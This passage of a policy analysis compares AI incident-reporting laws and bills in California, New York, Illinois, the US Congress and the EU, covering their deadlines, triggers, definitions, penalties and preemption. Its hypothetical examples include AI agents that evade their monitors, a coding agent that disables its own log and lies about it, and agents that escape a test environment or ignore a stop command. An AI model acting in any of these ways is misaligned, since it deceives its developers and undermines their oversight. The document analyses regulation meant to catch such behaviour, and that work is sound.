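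The mistaken summary is usually roughly right, because tests rarely kill or injure anyone. However, it suggests the wrong fix. Deleting the exception would add some reports of deceptive models, but weight thefts and break-ins that cause no injury would still go unreported because of the harm requirement.

The law also doesn't exempt models that the public can't use yet. The duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. There may be a gap during training, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model that misbehaves halfway through its first training run might not count as a frontier model yet. Its developer would already be a frontier developer, though, because that definition includes anyone who has started training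 and intends to pass the threshold.

### Fifteen days from discovery

The September analysis describes the deadline in its opening summary as 15 days "of the incident". The statute actually counts from "discovering the critical safety incident", which can be very much later. Here is an invented example:

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | A thief copies a model's weights |
| 5 March | The developer discovers the theft |
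| 20 June | Someone uses the copy to tamper with a water plant, and several people are injured |
| 1 August | The developer learns that the attacker used its model |
| 16 August | The report is due |

The developer knew about the theft in March but did not have to report it then, because it had not yet resulted in an injury. The state learns of the theft 168 days after it happened, even though the developer has met the deadline. Shortening the deadline to seven days would bring the report forward to 8 August, while restoring the July definition would bring it forward to 20 March.

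The law doesn't define discovery. It has no equivalent of the Moran bill's "reasonably believes", so a developer could argue that it only suspected the link to the water plant until it finished its investigation. The law also has no "should have known" standard. After filing, a company "may" send an amended report if it learns more, but the law requires neither an amendment nor a final report.

### The 24-hour duty

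The deadline shortens to 24 hours when a developer learns that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an authority appropriate to the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, which need not be the Office of Emergency Services. If an agent were interfering with a chemical plant in Texas, for example, it would be more useful to alert an authority there.

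The 24-hour duty has a serious drafting flaw, however. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and most of those now require harm to have already occurred. Suppose a developer learns on Monday that thieves have its model's weights and plan to use them in an attack on Wednesday. As far as I can tell, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn anyone, because the theft hasn't yet resulted in death or injury. The duty would apply after the first casualty if more were likely.

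This looks like an accident of the amendments. The 24-hour duty made sense when the Assembly committee proposed it in July 2025, because any theft of weights was then a critical safety incident. Legislators later narrowed that definition but left the duty unchanged. A responsible company would presumably call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to, but the emergency provision of an AI safety law ought to cover the clearest kind of emergency.

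SB 53 is also unclear about whether a company that alerts the police within 24 hours still owes the state a report by day 15. The longer deadline is "subject to" the shorter one, which could mean that the alert replaces the report or only that the alert must come first. The second reading makes more sense, because the first would leave the most dangerous cases out of the state's records.

### Who sees the reports

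Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after they "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators might receive versions with trade secrets removed.

Confidentiality is most of the protection a reporting company gets. SB 53 has no safe harbour like the one in the Moran bill. It doesn't stop the Attorney General from using a report as evidence, or a court from admitting one in a lawsuit. That could make companies cautious about what they write, and the law requires only the date, an answer to the question about internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of the incident and the reasons it qualifies.

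The public will get an annual summary of anonymised, combined details. The state's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. Companies will be hard to keep anonymous in an industry this small. If the summary mentions one loss of control that injured three people, most readers will be able to guess the company.

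A second confidential channel may turn out to be more informative. Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates) must send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are required even if no one has been hurt, so a candid one could reveal that agents keep evading their monitors. But each developer summarizes its own assessments and can describe a bad quarter in very general terms.

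The government may also learn of dangers from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies have no matching duty to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services.

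### Penalties and federal rules

Every frontier developer has to report, but the civil penalty applies only to the large ones. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model past the threshold has the same 15 days as Google, but SB 53 sets no fine if it misses the deadline. A large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Unlike the Moran bill, SB 53 doesn't add a penalty for each day of delay.

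SB 53 also lets California step back if the federal government adopts rules of its own. The process has three steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's.
2. A developer declares that it will comply with the federal standard instead.
3. Meeting the federal standard then counts as meeting the state one, and breaching it counts as breaching state law.

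The federal rule doesn't have to require that any reports go to California, so the state could end up enforcing a reporting duty without ever receiving the reports. The Office can also designate federal guidance documents. If it designated voluntary guidance, state law would bind a developer that opted in to follow it, although no federal agency could enforce it.

The Office would find it hard to decide whether the Moran bill is "substantially equivalent" to California's rule. The bill sets a seven-day deadline, stricter than California's 15 days, and covers attempted thefts and escapes that California leaves out. But it has no general category for harm, which is the basis of most of California's definition.

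### How the state has run it

Developers and members of the public can file confidential reports through the Office's online portal, which the California Cybersecurity Integration Center describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, SB 53's official name. The Office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

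The state doesn't seem to have published how many people work on the reports or how many reports it has received. It could easily have received very few. The law defines incidents so narrowly that even if there were no reports, we could conclude almost nothing about how often frontier models go wrong.

SB 53 gives the Office no power to demand documents, interview staff or order a fix. LawAI found it unclear what consequences a report would have. The state's most forceful response to the incidents of 2026 came from the Attorney General, who subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

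In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53. It describes the law as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and the government checks. The guide lists the triage of incident information (how officials decide which reports need attention first) among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the advice has some chance of being used.

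Reports this short are hard to triage. An official would obviously put a developer's report that its agent contributed to an injury ahead of a member of the public's report that a chatbot is plotting against its maker. But "a short and plain statement" of the injury may not include whether the agent is still running or whether other companies use the same faulty safeguard. The "verify" half of the approach requires follow-up questions, which SB 53 doesn't oblige a developer to answer.

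### Proposals since the summer

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It was the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

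The word "could" would be a real improvement, because it removes the need for an injury. The rest of the definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but leaves out many other incidents. An agent that deleted another company's data without exposing it might not qualify. An agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitors or a thief who took its weights would not qualify either, since no third party's secrets are involved.

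Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, Pho reports. Newsom revived parts of it on 18 September, including a "kill switch" for frontier models, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those that large developers had recently disclosed.

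Newsom had already signed two related bills that month, neither of which changes what developers have to report. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

Legislators held a hearing on SB 53 on 27 October. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the Legislature returned. The recommendations followed on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and state power to order an emergency shutdown, but it does not specify a new reporting deadline.

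Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until a bill passes, the 2025 definition stands. The law's yearly review, due to start by 1 January 2027, covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers.

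If legislators remove the harm requirement, they will have to reconsider the fifteen-day deadline. Fifteen days makes little difference when a company has already waited months to see whether anyone gets hurt, but it would matter much more for a theft of weights that became reportable on the day the company found it.

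## 72 hours in New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but they give developers 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also sets a 72-hour deadline. Unlike California's law, it covers stolen weights and loss of control even if no one is injured.

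That condition matters far more than the number of hours. In the earlier water plant example, the developer discovers on 5 March that someone has copied its model's weights, an attacker uses the copy to injure people on 20 June, and the developer learns of the connection on 1 August.

| Law or bill | Window | Report due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days | 16 August |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 4 August |
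| Moran bill | Up to 7 days | 12 March at the latest |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 8 March |

The two new state laws will still make California's deadline much less important. New York's law applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, wherever the incident happens. A developer whose chatbot is available in New York will therefore have three days to report a Texas incident to New York, while California's deadline will fall 12 days later.

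### New York kept the deadline and gave up the definition

New York's legislature originally passed a much broader law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered four kinds of "safety incident" that could be reportable even if nobody was hurt. But the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", where critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Developers and regulators would have argued about that condition too. The theft of a model that could help design a pathogen would plainly have increased the risk, but a developer might have denied that the theft of a weaker model was evidence of any increase.

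Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced all of it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators then negotiated a few stronger measures back in. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

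The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the rewritten version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. It changed nearly everything about the reporting duty except the number of hours:

| | Signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Theft, escape, accidental release or unauthorised access that shows increased risk | Unauthorised access, modification or removal that results in death or bodily injury |
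| Model acting on its own | Behaviour no user requested that shows increased risk | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
| Failed safeguards | Critical failure of any technical or administrative control that shows increased risk | Not an incident in itself |
| Unauthorised use | Any that shows increased risk | Not an incident in itself |
| Deception of the developer | No separate category | Same as California |
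| Recipient | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Window | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025) describes the 72-hour deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Legislators probably should have fought for the original definition instead. In the water-plant example, the 72-hour deadline brings the report forward by 12 days compared with California's. The original definition would have brought it forward by another 149 days, assuming the theft met its condition.

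New York's original law was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after signing. Hochul signed amendments on 27 March that moved the date to 1 January 2027, so the original, stricter version seems to have been in force for about a week.

As in California, every frontier developer has to report, but the fines apply only to large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. The original law defined large developers by what they spent on computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the new definition, a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could spend billions of dollars on training and still face no fine for missing the deadline.

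### A financial regulator as the recipient

The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, is an unusual place to send reports about AI models, but it has some advantages. Large developers will pay the new office's costs, so it won't depend entirely on the state budget. The office can also pass reports to other government bodies at its discretion. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing confidential AI safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have.

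The initial report requires as little information as California's. But New York's office can make rules, and the statute specifically allows it to consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. For example, it could require a report on the cause within 60 days. It probably couldn't require developers to report a theft of weights that injured nobody, because a developer would argue that the rule contradicts the statute's definition.

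If a developer chooses to follow an equivalent federal standard, New York also requires it to send the state office a copy of each report when it files with the federal government. This fixes a problem with California's arrangement for federal rules, which could leave that state without the reports.

The law protects employees less than California's does, however. *The new frontier*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists California's whistleblower provisions among the remaining differences between the two laws. Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has missed a deadline, particularly if the incident left no trace on anyone else's systems.

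### When the 72 hours begin

New York's reporting window starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Early summaries, including Fisher Phillips' and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), mention only the determination. If that were the only trigger, a developer could investigate for months and still report on time.

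Because of the word "or", a developer might claim that meeting either deadline is enough. That reading would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless, so a court would probably apply whichever deadline comes first. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act avoid the problem by using only the reasonable-belief trigger.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is stricter than the Moran bill's, which requires the developer to actually know or believe that something reportable has happened. Suppose an engineer reads a log at nine on Monday morning that shows an unknown account downloading a model's weights. The engineer assumes it was a backup, and nobody realises the mistake until Friday. Under the FRONTIER Act, a regulator could argue that the company had learned sufficient facts on Monday and that its report was due at nine on Thursday morning, before anyone there believed there had been a theft. Under the Moran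 bill, the reporting period would start on Friday.

A company still has to learn the facts, though. If nobody opens the log, the 72 hours don't start under any of these texts.

All three also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24 hours start when the developer "discovers" the danger, which seems to require more than the 72-hour trigger of having facts that would support a reasonable belief. A developer could have enough facts on Monday for the ordinary report to be due on Thursday, then argue that it didn't discover the imminent danger until Thursday evening. On that reading, the emergency warning would be due a day after the ordinary report. This is almost certainly a drafting error, and using the reasonable-belief trigger for both duties would fix it.

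New York and Illinois also inherited the worse flaw in California's emergency reporting duty, which might not cover a planned attack using stolen model weights until somebody is hurt.

### Two recipients in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours. The emergency warning must go to the appropriate police or public safety authority within 24 hours. Unlike California's law, the Act doesn't make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the emergency one, so a developer that has warned the police clearly must still report the incident to the state.

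The statute doesn't set a general start date. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the law as a whole, including incident reporting. Large developers don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an independent auditor until 1 January 2028. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. For a year, then, Illinois will require incident reports but not a written process for identifying incidents. In practice, large developers already need such a process for California.

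Sending every report to the Attorney General means that the office that can act on it doesn't have to wait for another agency to forward it. In New York, the Department of Financial Services only has to consider passing a report on. But the Illinois Attorney General is also the only official who can sue for penalties, and the law doesn't prevent a report from being used as evidence. Suppose a developer reports that an agent injured someone when a monitor had been broken for three weeks. If the company's own framework promised continuous monitoring, the report could help the Attorney General prove a separate violation, which carries a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million if it isn't the first. The company's lawyers would therefore want the "short and plain statement" to disclose as little as possible.

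Illinois is the strictest of the three states about accepting federal rules in place of its own. It will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, including audits of incident reporting. The Moran bill has no audit requirement, so complying with it would not satisfy Illinois. Following the voluntary federal guidance on control incidents would not satisfy Illinois either, though California could in principle designate that guidance.

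Dunne (2026) describes the three states' rules as an apparently coordinated set in which California provides transparency, New York adds incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois adds audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats them as a group, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The shared definitions make it easier for a company to comply with all three. But New York adopted California's definition because its governor insisted on it, against the preference of the legislators who wrote the bill. All three states also require an injury before a model's theft becomes reportable, so none of them covers the gap in the others.

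### Why 72 hours

None of the three texts gives a reason for setting the deadline at 72 hours. According to New York's legislative findings, timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". That supports a short deadline, but it would support 48 hours or five days equally well.

Legislators most likely borrowed the 72-hour deadline. Europe's privacy law had already made it familiar for reporting data breaches, California's failed SB 1047 applied it to AI incidents in 2024, and New York's bill used it in 2025. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act then repeated both the deadline and New York's phrase about facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief. In the statement accompanying the signing of New York's bill, Governor Hochul presented the shorter deadline as an improvement on the one in California's enacted law, according to IAPP.

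Borrowing the 72-hour deadline makes some practical sense, because large companies already have staff who know how to file a report in three days. But a company that loses customer data usually knows that it has had a data breach and that this has a legal meaning, while a developer whose agent has behaved strangely may spend most of the 72 hours working out whether the event meets the definition of a reportable incident.

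The Frontier Model Forum's general objection to short deadlines, that they assume a finished investigation, is weaker against the state laws than it seems. A developer can write a date and a few plain sentences in an afternoon, and the reasonable-belief trigger means the state expects a report before the company is certain. However, New York and Illinois do require a legal judgment within three days about whether the model caused an injury or demonstrated greater catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster sensibly advises developers to build a process for detecting and reporting incidents that can meet both the 72-hour and the 24-hour deadlines, since there won't be time to design one after an incident.

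### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft already included many of the states' frontier safety provisions, including critical safety incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

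For the new bill, the sponsors kept the older draft's parts on frontier models, shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and dropped the whistleblower protections. Illinois had adopted its own 72-hour rule in the meantime, and the Hugging Face break-in had become public, so either could have prompted the shorter deadline. The older draft remains a proposal that nobody has formally introduced, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

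The more important change is in what developers have to report. The FRONTIER Act, in the text on Representative Trahan's House website, has the same four categories as the state laws, with these differences:

| Category | New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
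| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes | Yes, and assistance with cyber weapons counts as a source of such risk |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| Deception of the developer | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The same |

This solves the main problem with the state definitions, but it removes the injury condition without adding another threshold. Suppose an engineer opens a folder of model weights without permission on Friday evening to restart a crashed job. Under a literal reading, this is unauthorised access, and the company must tell the Department of Commerce by Monday evening. The category also doesn't exclude weights that a developer has already published. If the licence forbids certain changes and a hobbyist makes one anyway, that is arguably an unauthorised modification. In New York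 and Illinois, the injury condition excludes such cases.

"Loss of control" is harder to apply, because the bill doesn't define it. An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company's server has presumably escaped its developer's control. It's less clear whether the term covers an agent that ignores a stop command for 40 seconds, or one that follows an intruder's instructions. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control" of its developer or user. A court might give "loss of control" the same meaning, or it might conclude that the drafters used different words because they meant something different. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive the reports, could make rules about their format and contents, but the bill doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary define an incident. A short list of examples in the statute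 would prevent many disputes.

Like the state laws, the bill exempts testing only in the category on deception. The narrow exemption matters more in this bill because a loss of control during a test is reportable even if nobody is hurt. Unlike the Moran bill, the FRONTIER Act doesn't cover failed attempts to steal weights or the discovery of a dangerous capability. If a developer found that its model could help novices make a nerve agent, the Moran bill would require it to report this within seven days. The finding would not be an incident under the FRONTIER Act, although a large developer would have to include any resulting risk assessment in its regular summaries to Commerce and in the report it publishes when it releases the model.

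The 24-hour duty works better in the FRONTIER Act than in the states, because a theft of weights is an incident as soon as it happens. If a developer learned that thieves planned an attack for the next day, it would have to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. But the 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a developer that has told law enforcement may not have to tell Commerce. On that reading, the department would miss the incidents that might justify an emergency order.

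### Fines, state prosecutors and what happens next

Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer that breaks the reporting rule could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A report filed 30 days late could therefore cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois. The federal fines would also apply to smaller developers, which the state penalties don't cover.

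Any state's attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports and regular risk summaries that developers send to Commerce. Those who opted in could also sue developers for the federal fines. They would normally have to notify the federal government first, and they couldn't sue a company over violations that the US Attorney General was already pursuing against it. But states opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue, so an Under Secretary who didn't want states involved could try to delay them by issuing none.

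The FRONTIER Act gives companies much less protection than the Moran bill. It requires Commerce to restrict access to incident reports but has no safe harbour against their use in court. It expressly exempts independent verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but not incident reports, which could be withheld only under general exemptions such as the one for confidential business information.

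The daily fines make the missing safe harbour more serious. A large developer must also comply with its own safety framework or face fines of up to $1 million a day. If the fault at the company with the broken monitor had lasted 90 days, an honest incident report could be evidence for a fine of up to $90 million. The company would face further fines if it stayed silent and somebody found out, but its lawyers would have a strong reason to keep the report vague about dates. Barring the use of the report itself as evidence, while still allowing facts that investigators find independently, would reduce this incentive without giving the company immunity.

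Commerce could do more with a report than any of the three state agencies. For the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment by an independent verifier after a critical safety incident. The verifier would have access to the company's records, staff and systems, so the follow-up wouldn't depend on what the company reported. The Secretary could also suspend any model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, including one from a smaller developer. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review every developer's report, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require urgent reports to go to the Secretary.

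### What would happen to the state laws

Axios noted that President Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override by federal statute, state laws on transparency about frontier risks, independent auditing and incident reporting. This preemption is narrower than in the Great American AI Act draft, which would have blocked state laws on AI model development generally, but it has no end date, while the draft's would have expired after three years.

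The bill's sponsors list the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override, but the text is less clear. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects, but doesn't define "new". If it means obligations created after the federal law, the three existing state laws would survive. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, a state could perhaps keep a rule that duplicates the federal rule but not one that adds to it. The word "enforce" suggests that Congress wants to stop states from applying laws they already have. A company contesting a New York fine would certainly argue this, and the state would rely on the word "new".

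If the sponsors' reading is right, the FRONTIER Act would replace state deadlines that apply mostly after an injury with a national one that applies to every theft of weights. A state attorney general who opted in would receive more reports than under the state's own law, but New York's Department of Financial Services would have no right to them because only attorneys general can opt in.

The bill would also block state reporting rules for a wider range of events than developers must report federally, including any "material failure of a safety mitigation". Suppose the filter that stops a model answering questions about nerve agents fails for a week, and nobody is known to have exploited it. The developer wouldn't have to report this to Commerce, because the failure involves no stolen weights, harm, loss of control or deception. California couldn't require a report either, even though its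 governor's advisers have just recommended a wider definition of incidents. States could still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as data-breach rules, and could regulate the businesses that use the models.

The bill gives Commerce 180 days after enactment to set up the system through which developers must file, but its block on state rules has no delayed start. If the block did override the existing state laws, developers might have no working duty to report to anyone for up to six months. Congress could prevent this by delaying the block until the federal system was open.

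The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

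## Two to fifteen days under European Union rules

The European Union's voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines by the kind of harm. The developer of a highly capable model has two days to report that the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Act, the law behind the code, requires these developers only to report "without undue delay".

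### Who has to report, and what counts

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to highly capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, according to *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the text from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

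Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers any event or malfunction in which an AI system causes one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

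- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU rules are almost the reverse of the Moran bill. The hospital agent that shuts down the wrong equipment and kills a patient falls outside the bill's first six categories but is plainly a serious incident in the EU. The coding agent that switches off its own log and lies about it is reportable under the Moran bill but probably not in the EU, because nobody was harmed.

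The EU definition also has no minimum number of casualties, and the model doesn't have to escape anyone's control. Because indirect causes count, a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could qualify if the conversations contributed to it. But the Act doesn't specify how much harm is "serious", and DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticised the definition's undefined and vague terms. California's definition of a catastrophe at least gives a figure for property damage, though a very high one, $1 billion.

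### The four deadlines

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, replaces "without undue delay" with numbers. The incident rules are in Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
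| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

These are outer limits, so a provider that has all the facts about a death on the first day shouldn't wait until the tenth. The Code allows later reports "in exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define. Unlike the three US states, it has no separate 24-hour rule for cases where people are in imminent danger.

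A provider must report an incident if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the harm. The reporting period runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

The ten days start once a developer knows that its model was involved in a death and has good reason to suspect that the model was at fault, even without proof. For example, a hospital might tell a developer that its model was controlling some equipment when a patient died, though nobody knows yet whether the model or a faulty valve was to blame. That gives the developer enough reason to suspect its model, so the ten days start. If the developer hears only that a patient died at a hospital that uses several companies' models, it could argue that the ten days haven't started. A developer can therefore take its time finding out whether its model was involved.

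The Code doesn't attach a percentage to "reasonable likelihood". It is clearly a lower standard than certainty, and probably lower than California's "discovering".

Signatories must also look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and they must tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report problems. California's law and the Moran bill have no comparable duty. The Code doesn't set a penalty for an inadequate search, but a regulator could at least ask a signatory why it missed an incident that was in the newspapers.

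### The first report and the ones after it

The initial report must cover the start and end dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and anything the provider thinks the authorities should do. This is far more than California's "short and plain statement". But the provider only has to report to the best of its knowledge, and it can note which information it doesn't have yet. The root-cause analysis can wait for a later report.

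The provider must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with the root-cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

The water plant example shows how these stages fit together. As before, a thief copies a model's weights in March and someone uses the copy in an attack in June. This version adds the dates on which the developer resolves each incident.

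| Date | What happens | What the Code requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | A thief copies the weights | Nothing yet |
| 5 March | The developer discovers the theft | The five days start |
| 10 March | The investigation continues | Initial report on the theft |
| 7 April | The developer is still replacing its access controls | Intermediate report |
| 20 April | The new controls are working and the developer has reassessed the risk | The 60 days start |
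| 19 June | The developer has found out how the thief got in | Final report on the theft |
| 20 June | An attacker uses the copy to tamper with a water plant, and several people are injured | Nothing yet |
| 1 August | The developer learns that the attacker used its model | The two days start |
| 3 August | The plant is still out of action | Initial report on the attack |
| 31 August | The developer is still helping investigators | Intermediate report |
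| 10 September | The developer has done what it can to repair the harm and limit the risk | The 60 days start |
| 9 November | The investigation is complete | Final report on the attack |

The AI Office hears about the theft on 10 March, 159 days before California would. That is two days later than under the FRONTIER Act and two days earlier than the latest date under the Moran bill.

The example also shows a weakness in how the Code uses the word "resolved". Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks. A developer can't take back weights that somebody has already copied, so it can treat the theft as resolved while the thief still has them. In the example, the final report arrives the day before the attack. The Code would be better if it required periodic updates for as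 long as someone else has the stolen weights.

The August deadline depends on whether the disruption was "irreversible". If engineers restored the water supply that afternoon, the two-day rule might not apply. The attack would still be a serious cybersecurity breach, so the report would be due on 6 August.

### Is a breach a serious incident?

The five-day deadline may have a weak legal basis, because none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident is a cybersecurity breach. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3 of the Act, including "serious incident". On a strict reading, a theft of weights that has caused none of those harms isn't a serious incident, so the deadline doesn't apply. A break-in that caused serious property damage would still be reportable within five days instead of 15. But the deadline would not cover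 the thefts and break-ins that regulators most need to hear about early.

The Commission takes the broader view. As Fischer and Presta explain, its guidelines on general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. Two other arguments also support the Commission's view. A company that signed a document listing the theft of weights as reportable would struggle to argue credibly that it isn't. A regulator could also treat the theft as serious harm to property, given what the weights cost to produce, although the owner still has the original after a thief copies the file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and until it does, a developer would have a reasonable legal argument for not reporting a theft.

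MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes the Commission's template as practical guidance meant to make reports consistent. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office will treat the information as confidential under the Act. This gives companies less protection than the Moran bill's safe harbour. If a company reports that its monitor was broken for three weeks, it hasn't admitted fault, but the Code doesn't stop the Commission from using that fact against it.

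### What signing the Code does

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the commitments as "binding obligations" that signatories accept. That is too strong. Signing is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show that they comply with the Act by other appropriate methods.

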